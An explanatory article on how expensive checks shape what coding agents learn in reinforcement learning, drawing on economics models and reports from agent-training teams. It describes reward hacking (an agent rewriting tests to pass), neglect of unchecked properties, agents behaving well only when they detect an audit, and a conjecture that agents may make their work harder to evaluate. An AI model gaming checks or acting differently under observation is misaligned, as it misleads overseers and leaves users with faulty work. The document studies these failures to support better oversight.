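# How the cost of each verification step shapes what autonomous agents learn to optimize

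## What checks cost and where they run

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands, working toward a goal without a person directing each step. Research agents work the same way, though the commands they run are often experiments. Someone has to check the work, and some checks take much longer than others. A compiler can reject a faulty program in seconds, while trying out the finished product as a customer would may take hours.

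A check is any procedure that tests an agent's work, from compiling code to human review. Checks that take little time and money can run at every step or on every attempt, while those that take too much run rarely or never. An agent may therefore get thousands of results from a compiler for every response it gets from a user, and the worry is that it will learn to write code that compiles whether or not it meets the user's needs.

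### The inner loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. To fix a bug, an agent usually inspects the code, proposes a patch, runs tests and revises, according to *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). This cycle of editing, running a check and reading the result is the agent's inner loop.

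Nothing in the loop requires an agent to run a check after each edit. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran seven coding models and found that a recognisable checking command followed only 6.2–13.6% of editing turns before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent may therefore skip a check even when running it at every step would take few resources.

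A check takes time, computing, tokens, a maintained environment to run in, and people's attention. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. The output of a check joins the prompt and stays there, so the model processes a long test log again at each later query, although caching makes the repeats cheaper. The log also takes up room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. Lin and colleagues point out that running a project's tests requires the right language version and every dependency, which in practice means maintaining a tested software image for each repository and release.

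### Checks in order of expense

Compiling and type checking sit at the bottom. A compiler translates source code into a runnable program, and a type checker confirms that the pieces fit, for example that a function expecting a number never receives text. Both detect malformed code and mismatched parts. Neither detects a well-formed program that computes the wrong answer. On a small project they take seconds, return a short list of errors and need little beyond the compiler and the project's libraries. (The order is loose. A full build of a large codebase can take longer than its unit tests.)

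A unit test runs one function or class on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Bender explains that Google keeps its smallest tests fast by requiring them to run in a single process without touching the network or the disk. Such tests detect logic errors in the code under test, but only for inputs that somebody thought of. To stay small, they often replace a real database or service with a stand-in, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

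Integration tests run several components together, such as a server and its database, and so detect mismatches between them that stand-ins hide. Graves notes in *Larger Testing*, a later chapter of the same book, that the engineer who writes a stand-in usually did not write the real component and may be wrong about how it behaves. Integration tests also require starting more processes and maintaining more of the environment, and this overhead tends to grow. Bender describes a test that waits five seconds for a single dependency and, some years and a dozen services later, takes five minutes.

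An end-to-end check uses the finished product as its user would. It can detect faulty configuration, failure under heavy traffic and behaviour that appears only when all the parts run at once. Graves names configuration changes as the leading cause of Google's major outages. Google's large tests have a default time limit of 15 minutes or an hour, though some run for hours or days, according to O'Reilly's extract *Larger Testing*. They can also be flaky, meaning that they pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. A post on the Google Testing Blog counted around 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a week, less than 2% of the total, and found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky. An agent that mistakes a flaky failure for a real fault can spend many steps trying to repair working code.

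Human programmers also limit their use of these checks. Bender recommends a mix of roughly 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests, and reports that teams often run the large tests only when they build and release. People run a suite less often as it gets slower, and some Google engineers with slow suites skipped the tests altogether.

Human review is the most expensive check in ordinary use. A reviewer can notice problems that automated tests can miss, such as a patch that solves the wrong problem, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to maintain. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the model-evaluation organisation METR studied whether project maintainers would merge patches that had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after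 an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the figure is a better measure of what the tests missed than of what agents can do.

Human reviewers are also scarce. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, a team that builds software with Codex reports that human capacity for quality assurance became its bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and that it handed almost all review to other agents. Review by agents is far cheaper than review by people. When Zhang and colleagues added a separate model as critic, the total cost of a run, including the revisions that followed, rose to 1.13–1.25 times the baseline on a benchmark of command-line tasks and to at most 1.04 times on SWE-bench Verified.

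### How training multiplies the price

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and one or more checks turn the result into a number called the reward. Each complete attempt is a rollout, which for an agent includes every edit, command and output. Training then changes the weights to make the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely.

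How high is high depends on the other attempts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, set out a common method, group relative policy optimization, in which the model makes N attempts at the same task and each attempt i gets an "advantage" relative to its group:

advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

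Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the unit tests and 0 for failing, and two attempts out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that task from the reward.

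On-policy training uses only fresh attempts by the current model. Once the weights change, earlier rollouts come from a model that no longer exists, and the agent has to run its code all over again. This is why the price of a single execution matters so much. If every step of every attempt executes something, the machine time for one training task is

N attempts × T steps × c seconds per execution.

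An agent that makes 8 attempts at a task, with 30 steps per attempt and one execution per step, runs code 240 times. At 200 seconds per execution, the task uses 13.3 machine-hours. At 15 seconds, it uses one. The numbers of attempts and steps are illustrative, but the two durations are close to what Zhou and colleagues measured for machine-learning code on full-sized and miniature datasets, respectively. Over a thousand training tasks, the totals are 13,300 and 1,000 machine-hours. Running the eight attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the machine-hours.

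Placement matters as much as price. A check that runs once, at the end of each attempt, escapes the factor T:

| Machine time for one task, 8 attempts of 30 steps | 15-second check | 200-second check | One-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1 hour | 13.3 hours | 240 hours |
| Once per attempt | 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 8 hours |

Most budgets can't cover an hour-long end-to-end check at every step, but running it only as a final grade is feasible, though expensive. Human review is even less practical, because teams can't add engineers as easily as they add machines. If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each of the eight attempts at each task, a thousand tasks would take about 2,670 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

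### Three routes from a check to behaviour

A check can shape what an agent does through training. It can also guide the agent within a single run, as when the output of a failing test enters the prompt and the model responds to it without any change to its weights. Or it can select among several finished attempts. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares the last two uses. In one arrangement, the agent completes three rollouts and a verifier picks one; in another, the agent proposes three candidate actions at every step and the verifier picks which to take.

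Strictly speaking, an agent learns only during training. If it ignores a program's start-up time, its training may never have rewarded a fast start, or its current loop may simply not measure start-up time. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Adding a timing check to the loop may fix the second problem at once, while the first may return whenever that check is absent. Experiments that change the checks on a trained agent can therefore show what it responds to, but not what it has learned.

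Selection can also feed training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that it used an automated evaluator to choose among finished pieces of long-running work. Training on the chosen pieces gave better results than training on a random sample.

### Cost is one thing, coverage another

Coverage is the share of the properties people care about that a set of checks can detect. (Programmers also use the word for the share of code lines that a test suite executes, which is a much weaker measure, since a test can execute a line without checking what it did.) Cost and coverage tend to rise together, so they are easy to confuse, but either can change without the other. For example, a one-second test that confirms the total on an invoice could gain a line that also confirms the tax, which would raise coverage while the test still took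 a second. If the original test instead had to wait for a slow shared server, it could take a minute and detect nothing more.

Google's engineers make nearly the same distinction. Bender separates a test's size, the resources it takes to run, from its scope, the code it verifies, and gives examples where one is large and the other small. A test of a whole server endpoint can be small if stand-ins replace everything outside the process, and a test of one date picker may need an entire browser. An experiment that replaces thin tests with thorough ones changes coverage, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a check only gets slower or more expensive.

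Low coverage causes trouble because every check is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy without doing what it was meant to measure, as when a coding agent rewrites a test so that it passes. Drift is the decline or neglect of a property that no running check detects. If two attempts pass the same tests but one doubles the program's start-up time, both get the same reward, so the advantage formula doesn't favour the faster program. If the slow version is also easier to write, the agent may well make a habit of writing it.

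People respond to targets similarly. Bender describes teams that required their tests to execute at least 80% of lines of code, then found that engineers treated the minimum as a maximum.

The Qwen Team adds another property, robustness, which means that a check's verdicts stay reliable while a model is training hard against them. According to the team, unit tests are cheap and fairly robust but capture only a small part of what users intend. Language models acting as judges are cheap and capture more, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert review captures the most and is hard to fool, but it cannot run at the scale of training.

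### The problem as posed in 2016

This problem predates coding agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five practical research problems, including an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". It distinguishes this from the case where a designer writes down the wrong objective. Here the designer knows the right objective, or at least knows whom to ask, but cannot evaluate it often enough.

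Amodei and colleagues gave the example of an office-cleaning robot whose true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A glance at the floor would miss a mess that the robot had hidden under the rug, which a thorough inspection would penalise. Amodei and colleagues therefore expected such approximations to make reward hacking and unintended side effects worse.

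"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also sketches a possible solution, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, either a random subset or ones it asks about, but is evaluated on all of them. It would have to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and under what conditions. A cleaning robot that had learned this properly would avoid hiding a mess, because doing so breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true reward. The paper suggests toy experiments but reports none.

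Nine years later, the same constraint appears in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Human oversight is still too costly to apply to every action in training, and even more so once a system is in use, so a cheaper AI judge stands in. The judge is less accurate than human oversight and typically weaker than the system it oversees. According to the paper, a limited amount of expensive oversight should be enough to prevent harm in the average case, but rare failures remain a concern because a small sample of careful checks can easily miss them.

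## Economic and mathematical models of unequal checking

Economists studied a human version of this problem long before coding agents existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an employer and a worker whose job has several parts, some easy to measure and some hard. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may work harder, but they may also drill the tested skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Critics of such schemes said that a fixed salary would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when it is.

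### A worker with several tasks

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost that rises with effort. The employer benefits from the effort but sees only noisy signals of it, x₁, x₂ and so on, and pays

wage = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + β

Here β is a fixed salary and each α is a commission rate. Noisy signals make commission income uncertain, so a risk-averse worker wants compensation. The best rates maximise the employer's benefit minus both the worker's effort cost and the cost of the risk.

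If the tasks don't interact, each rate depends only on its own task. If they do, the right rate for one task also depends on how well the employer can measure the others. Suppose there is a signal for task 1 (basic skills) and none for task 2 (higher-order thinking). When the worker does some of both, the best rate for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the signal.

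When the signal is perfect (σ² = 0) and B₁ and B₂ both equal 1, the best rate depends on how the tasks interact. If they don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the best rate is 1, the full value of the work. The rate falls to 0.5 if C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and to zero if the two are equal. Even a completely accurate check can therefore warrant a weak reward or none, because rewarding one task draws effort away from the other. If C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier, the rate rises above 1.

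Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a starker case, in which a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some effort on these unmeasured qualities, and the contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay. On a fixed wage, the contractor will divide those hours however the homeowner likes. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor will spend every hour on finishing on time and none on the unmeasured qualities. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

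Studies of electronics firms found that the perceived difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives. This fits the model, because independent representatives work on stronger incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first worker don't draw effort away from the second's tasks.

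The fixed wage is harder to apply to AI. It works because the contractor is already willing to do a decent job, whereas a model in reinforcement learning learns nothing from a constant reward. Weakening the reward for passing unit tests makes sense only if earlier training has given the model good habits that a stronger reward would erode.

### Wang and Huang's version for AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that

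1. the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, with N at least 2;
2. the evaluation captures only K of them, with K less than N;
3. the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation;
4. the agent has a limited budget of effort;
5. each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does some fixed fraction of the pairs of tools.

The main result needs only the first four. Dimension i has a value wᵢ to the designer, and effort on it has diminishing returns. Ideally, the agent would maximise the sum of the qualities weighted by these values. Wang and Huang assume that it behaves as if it used different weights:

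- for a checked dimension, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unchecked dimension, (1 − λ)wᵢ

The reward for dimension i is rᵢ. The share of the agent's motivation that comes from the check is λ, which lies between 0 and 1. The rest comes from whichever of the designer's real goals the agent has absorbed. "Motivation" here describes only behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

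The proof compares the agent's allocation of effort with the ideal one. In both, the last unit of effort must bring the same weighted return in every dimension, since otherwise moving some effort would raise the total. Now divide each of the agent's weights by the true value wᵢ. An unchecked dimension gets a ratio of 1 − λ. A checked one gets 1 − λ plus λrᵢ/wᵢ, which is always higher. Suppose that an unchecked dimension still received at least its ideal effort. Every other unchecked dimension would then have to receive at least its ideal effort too, and every checked one more than its ideal. The total would exceed the budget, which is impossible. Unchecked dimensions therefore get too little effort, and because the ideal allocation is the only best one, total value falls. (If returns start low enough, the ideal effort on some dimension may be zero, and then there is nothing to lose on it.)

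The proof is sound, but it relies on more than the axioms. The weights assume that the evaluation sees each dimension either directly or not at all. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are dimensions. Imagine an end-to-end check whose single score equals the total value of the work. It produces one number, yet an agent that maximised it would choose the ideal allocation. Wang and Huang dismiss such a check because a single score can steer the agent in only one direction, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. What matters is whether people value some property that has no effect on the score. (A single score may still be slow to learn from, since it doesn't show which step went wrong.)

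### An example with two properties

Suppose a program has two equally valuable properties, correct output and easy maintenance, and tests check only the first. The quality of each property equals the square root of the effort the agent spends on it. The reward for correctness equals its true value of 1, and λ is 0.8. The agent then places a weight of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 on correctness and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on maintenance.

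With square-root returns, the best split of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, here 1 to 0.04. Maintenance gets 1/26 of the effort, or about 4%, instead of half. With a total effort of 1, total value is √(25/26) + √(1/26) ≈ 1.18, about 17% less than the 1.41 from an even split.

| Share of motivation from the check (λ) | Effort on the unchecked property | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|
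| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 26% |
| 100% | 0% | 29% |

Even complete neglect reduces total value by only 29% here, because total value is a sum and extra correctness partly makes up for poor maintenance. Some properties can't make up for each other this way. A correct program that nobody can install is worthless, like the contractor's job done with no attention to detail. If total value were the product of the two qualities and the agent split its effort 25 to 1 as before, the loss would be about 62%.

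### Changing the assumptions

In the example, the agent gives maintenance 1/26 of its effort, whatever the size of its budget. With thirteen times the budget, maintenance would get as much effort as an even split of the original budget would have given it. Cheaper computing could therefore make the neglect harder to notice without changing the split.

The shape of the reward matters more. Wang and Huang's agent always gains by improving a checked quality further, but a unit test usually either passes or fails. Suppose the test passes once correctness reaches its ideal level, and passing is worth the effort. More work on correctness then brings no further reward from the test, so the agent divides its remaining effort according to its own goals and ends up with an even split. This result requires the agent to have its own goals and to keep working after the test passes. If training also rewards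 short attempts, the agent may stop at that point.

Wang and Huang also give each property its own effort, but in practice one piece of programming work often affects several properties. Splitting a program into small, clear modules can make it easier to get right and to maintain, whereas copying and pasting a fix may pass the test but make later changes harder. To model this, let each unit of correctness also add s units of maintenance quality, or remove |s| units if s is negative. With λ still at 0.8, the losses are as follows.

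| Effect of checked work on the unchecked property (s) | Loss of total value |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (harms it) | 37% |
| 0 (no effect) | 17% |
| 0.5 (helps it) | 8% |
| 1 (helps it as much as itself) | 4% |

When good design helps both properties, most of the problem goes away, even though the agent spends hardly any effort directly on maintenance. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but point out that some neglect remains unless every unchecked property is perfectly correlated with the checked ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula similarly justifies a stronger reward on the measurable task when the tasks make each other easier. For a given codebase, the important empirical question is therefore whether the easiest way to pass the tests tends to improve or damage the rest of the program.

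### Does coverage fall toward zero as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang also claim that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. They reason that each pair of interacting tools can go wrong in its own ways. For example, the agent might feed the output of a search tool into a database tool in the wrong format. By their count, T tools therefore create at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If the budget for building checks grows more slowly than the square of T, the share of dimensions with a check must fall toward zero.

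For example, if one in five pairs of tools interacts and the designer builds one check per tool, 5 tools produce 7 dimensions and the checks cover 71% of them. Coverage falls to 53% with 10 tools and 17% with 50.

The arithmetic is right, but holding α constant is a strong assumption. It means that a tool in a set of fifty interacts with about ten times as many others as a tool in a set of five. Software engineers try to avoid this by limiting which parts can affect each other. If each tool interacts with only four others regardless of the set's size, there are three dimensions per tool, and one check per tool always gives 33% coverage. The claim also assumes that each dimension needs a separate check. One end-to-end trial can exercise many interactions at once, though each run costs much more.

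Wang and Huang's model includes the cost of building and maintaining a check but not the cost of running it. Their result is therefore about coverage, and the model doesn't account for checks that exist but are too expensive to run on every attempt.

Lower coverage doesn't always mean a larger loss, either. Wang and Huang's main result shows only that there is some distortion whenever coverage is incomplete, although they say it shows distortion rising as coverage falls. Extending the earlier example to many equally valuable properties gives two different patterns, depending on what happens to the reward.

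| Share of properties with a check | Loss if each check keeps the same reward | Loss if the total reward stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 17% | 25% | 51% |
| 5% | 19% | 72% |
| 1% | 7% | 88% |

If each remaining check keeps its reward as the number of checks falls, the loss peaks when about one property in six has a check and then shrinks. Returns on effort toward the few checked properties diminish, and the agent's own goals lead it to spread the rest of its effort evenly. If the designer instead concentrates the same total reward on fewer checks, the loss keeps growing. Group relative policy optimization is probably closer to this second case, because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the strength of training about the same whether the reward reflects one property or twenty.

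Wang and Huang propose giving the same base model more tools and testing whether quality falls on the dimensions that nobody evaluates, but they ran no experiments. They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that a sufficiently capable agent would start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, which would reduce evaluation coverage.

### Random audits

A designer who can't run a long check on every attempt can still run it on some. In section 1's illustration, an hour-long check on all eight attempts at a task used eight machine-hours. Checking a random 10% of attempts would use an average of 48 machine-minutes per task.

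The agent weighs an audit by its expected reward, which is the chance of the audit multiplied by the reward it gives. Suppose returns still follow a square root, the agent cares only about reward (λ = 1), tests always check correctness, and an audit examines maintenance 10% of the time. If both checks give the same reward, the expected weights are 1 and 0.1. Their squares are 1 and 0.01, so maintenance gets 1/101 of the effort, or about 1%. If a fifth of the agent's motivation comes from the designer's goals, as before, maintenance gets about 7%. Infrequent audits that give no more reward than tests therefore accomplish little, at least when returns diminish this slowly.

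The remedy is to multiply the reward by ten when an audit happens. Since audits happen a tenth of the time, the expected weight is then 1, and the agent splits its effort evenly again. In general, the reward for a check that runs with probability p should be 1/p times its normal value.

The drawback is that rewards become noisier. An attempt with maintenance quality q now earns 10q one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average reward is still q but the standard deviation is 3q. Estimating the average to within about 10% (one standard error) takes about 900 attempts, 90 of them audited. The larger reward per audit also increases what an agent gains by fooling one.

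The noise causes particular trouble when training compares attempts within a group. In a group of eight, there is a 43% chance that no attempt is audited. If exactly one is, it will usually outscore the other seven because it was selected for audit, not because it was better. The designer could instead audit all eight attempts on a random tenth of tasks, which requires the same number of audits on average and subjects every attempt in a group to the same check. But dividing by the group's standard deviation would then cancel most of the tenfold reward multiplier, so the designer would have to apply the multiplier after that division.

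All of this assumes the agent can't tell when an audit is coming. Suppose it can, perhaps because an extra server runs on audit days. On audited attempts the weights are 1 and 10, so an agent driven only by reward puts 99% of its effort into maintenance. On the rest it puts none into maintenance, so nine products out of ten are unmaintainable. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, maintenance during audits and maintenance at other times are now separate tasks, and the employer measures only the first. The agent doesn't need to plan this, because training can reinforce different habits in the two situations as long as the model can tell them apart. It is safer to choose which attempts to audit after the agent has finished, and to make sure the working environment looks the same either way.

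### Omitted attributes and rewards that cost money to see

In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can at worst ignore an unchecked property. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) consider agents that can use such properties up. In their model, resources are limited and the agent's objective includes only some of the attributes a person values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* derives conditions under which pursuing such an objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

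For example, suppose two attributes, a and b, always add up to 2, and the person's utility is ln a + ln b, which falls without limit as either attribute approaches zero. The agent's objective includes only a. Starting from a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, utility is −0.45. As the agent increases a, utility rises to 0 when both equal 1, then falls back to −0.45 at a = 1.6 and reaches −3.9 by a = 1.99. Similarly, an agent speeding up a slow program could bring real benefits at first, then sacrifice readability for ever smaller gains in speed. Someone who tested the product only during the early improvement would conclude that the objective was good.

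Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome can improve if the person updates the objective over time. Rare human checks can therefore help by changing the objective, even if they don't produce a reward for individual attempts as random audits do. They need to happen often enough to change it before the agent has done much damage.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2016) studied agents that must pay a fee to check their reward. The reward counts whether or not the agent checks it, so a check is worth the fee only if it improves the agent's later choices enough to make up for it.

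Suppose an agent knows one way of doing a task that is worth 0.5 each time, and a second way that is worth either 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. Trying the second way once and paying a fee to observe the result reveals which. This trial loses 0.1 on average, plus the fee. If the second way is better, the agent gains 0.3 on every later use. The trial is worthwhile if the agent will do the task at least 4 times with a fee of 0.3, or at least 22 times with a fee of 3. Costly checks are therefore most useful early on and for choices that the agent will repeat many times.

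This example is simple because one observation is enough to answer the question. Krueger and colleagues explain that computing the exact value of information is intractable even in multi-armed bandits, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, so they tested rules of thumb instead. Unlike their agent, most language models do not estimate unobserved rewards during training. If nobody runs the end-to-end check, standard training proceeds as if the check didn't exist.

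### Which traits spread in training

The economic models assume an agent that divides a budget of effort. Training can also change unchecked properties without any such trade-off. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the output, the equation is

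change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait's score in a given output, and ω is the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. This can happen even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait.

Training can make slow-starting programs more common even when no check measures start-up time. Suppose that half of an agent's programs start slowly, and that these pass the tests 60% of the time while fast ones pass 40% of the time, because the slow design is easier to get right. An update makes every passing program 10% more likely and every failing one 10% less likely, so the share of slow programs rises from 50% to 51%. If training continued until every program passed, the share would reach 60% and stop, because slow and fast programs would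 then pass equally often. If the fast programs had passed more often at the start, their share would have risen instead. Here too, the result depends on whether the unchecked property is correlated with passing the check.

Soubki and colleagues first confirmed the equation in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Traits that correlated with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively with it declined. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. A hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing among four options, and a very small model may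 not have had much better to go on.

Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. To forecast a change, a developer also needs to know how training will alter those probabilities.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will earn reward and does that.

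*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Coding agents may be an example. A developer might train one on thousands of repositories, each with its own tests that take little compute to run. Working out what the tests measure helps the agent pass them in nearly all of the repositories, while a habit such as keeping start-up fast helps in only a few.

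## What builders of training environments report

Published accounts from several teams that train coding agents show how the time and money a check requires determine whether they use it as the reward.

### A five-minute limit on tests

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that the company developed with the Agentica team. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 4,500 real programming tasks, using 64 GPUs for six days.

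After each attempt, the system ran a selected sample of the project's tests. Some failed on the original code and should pass after a proper fix, while others already passed and had to keep passing. The reward was 1 if the patch passed every selected test within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Together AI chose this limit "to accelerate training"; the official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30 minutes.

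Running only a sample of the tests lowers coverage, since a patch may break something that only an omitted test would detect. The time limit changes the objective, because the agent now earns a reward only if its patch is correct and the tests finish within five minutes. A correct patch whose tests take eight minutes scores 0, the same as a wrong one.

Suppose four of eight attempts at a task are correct, but two of the correct ones make the tests take eight minutes. DeepSWE's training method calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other seven from its own reward, and does not divide the result by the standard deviation.

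| Attempts | 30-minute limit | 5-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, tests take 2 minutes | +0.57 | +0.86 |
| 2 correct, tests take 8 minutes | +0.57 | −0.29 |
| 4 wrong | −0.57 | −0.29 |

Under the shorter limit, training discourages the slow correct patches exactly as strongly as the wrong ones.

How often this happens depends on the project. If the tests normally take twenty seconds, the limit stops little except infinite loops, which are real failures. If they take ten minutes even with a perfect patch, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. For running times in between, the limit favours patches that keep the tests fast. That could be useful, since people generally want fast software, but a test suite's running time is a poor measure of the speed users experience.

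Whether a patch passes its tests within the time limit also depends on how busy the machines are. Each DeepSWE training step started 512 containers (isolated copies of a project's environment), and together with parallel experiments they overloaded and eventually crashed the software managing them. Together AI doesn't report how many correct patches timed out, so the limit may have had a large effect or almost none.

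### Limits on the attempt itself

Builders also limit how long the agent may work before anyone tests the result. DeepSWE's training run stopped attempts after 20 minutes, or earlier if they reached a maximum number of steps or filled the context window. These attempts were left out of training instead of being scored 0. Together AI reasoned that an agent may stumble on a correct patch without knowing it and then edit files at random. Rewarding such an attempt would reinforce the random edits too. In a comparison on a smaller model, leaving out the stopped attempts prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

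Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, chose an explicit penalty. Their agent, trained at the cloud company Nebius, got 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, minus

(steps taken − threshold) / (maximum steps − threshold)

once an attempt went past the threshold. With a maximum of 80 steps and an illustrative threshold of 40, a patch that passes after 60 steps earns 0.5, and one that passes after 80 earns nothing. The penalty counts steps, not minutes. A one-second type check and a ten-minute test run each use one step, so the penalty discourages both equally, although only one of them is expensive. An agent that is already past the threshold would do better to skip a check unless the check is likely enough to change the outcome.

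Cost also influenced the choice of tasks. Golubev and colleagues list "expensive and noisy evaluation" among the main difficulties of this kind of training. They kept 7,249 of the 21,336 available tasks, dropping those that changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines, and those whose tests were flaky over 50 runs. The flakiness came mostly from calls to external services or floating-point inaccuracies. Removing tasks with flaky tests makes the reward more reliable but gives the agent less practice with code that depends on outside services.

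Some training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) discard groups of attempts that finish too late. This doesn't give any attempt a bad score, but if some kinds of task are consistently slow, the model trains on fewer of them.

### Where the time goes

NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models on similar tasks. According to its *SWE RL Case Study* (February 2026), a training step took about 20 minutes at best for software engineering and about seven minutes for every other environment. An attempt could involve up to 100 rounds of querying the model and running a command, after which the system started a fresh container to run the final unit tests.

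NVIDIA wanted each training step to include 256 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 attempts, but settled for 16 tasks with 32 attempts at each, or 512. Each update to the model therefore drew on one-sixteenth as many tasks, which gives the peculiarities of each repository more influence. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a similar arrangement, with 16 tasks and 64 attempts at each.

The slow steps also affected which tasks the model trained on together. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on all kinds of tasks at once. A few months later, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gave software engineering a separate stage because its slow attempts held up the shorter tasks. According to the same report, mixed training helps prevent regressions on individual tasks. A separate stage presumably gives up some of this protection, since a decline in mathematical ability, for example, would not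 affect the reward while the model trains only on software.

NVIDIA attributes the delay mainly to its software, especially the speed at which the model generates text, rather than to the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026) likewise reports that the agent's own work takes up most of each attempt. Environment setup and verification add little time on average, but both occasionally take far longer than usual. When training waits for every attempt to finish, as Golubev and colleagues' did, the slowest one holds up the rest. A strict time limit can therefore be attractive even when the typical test run is short.

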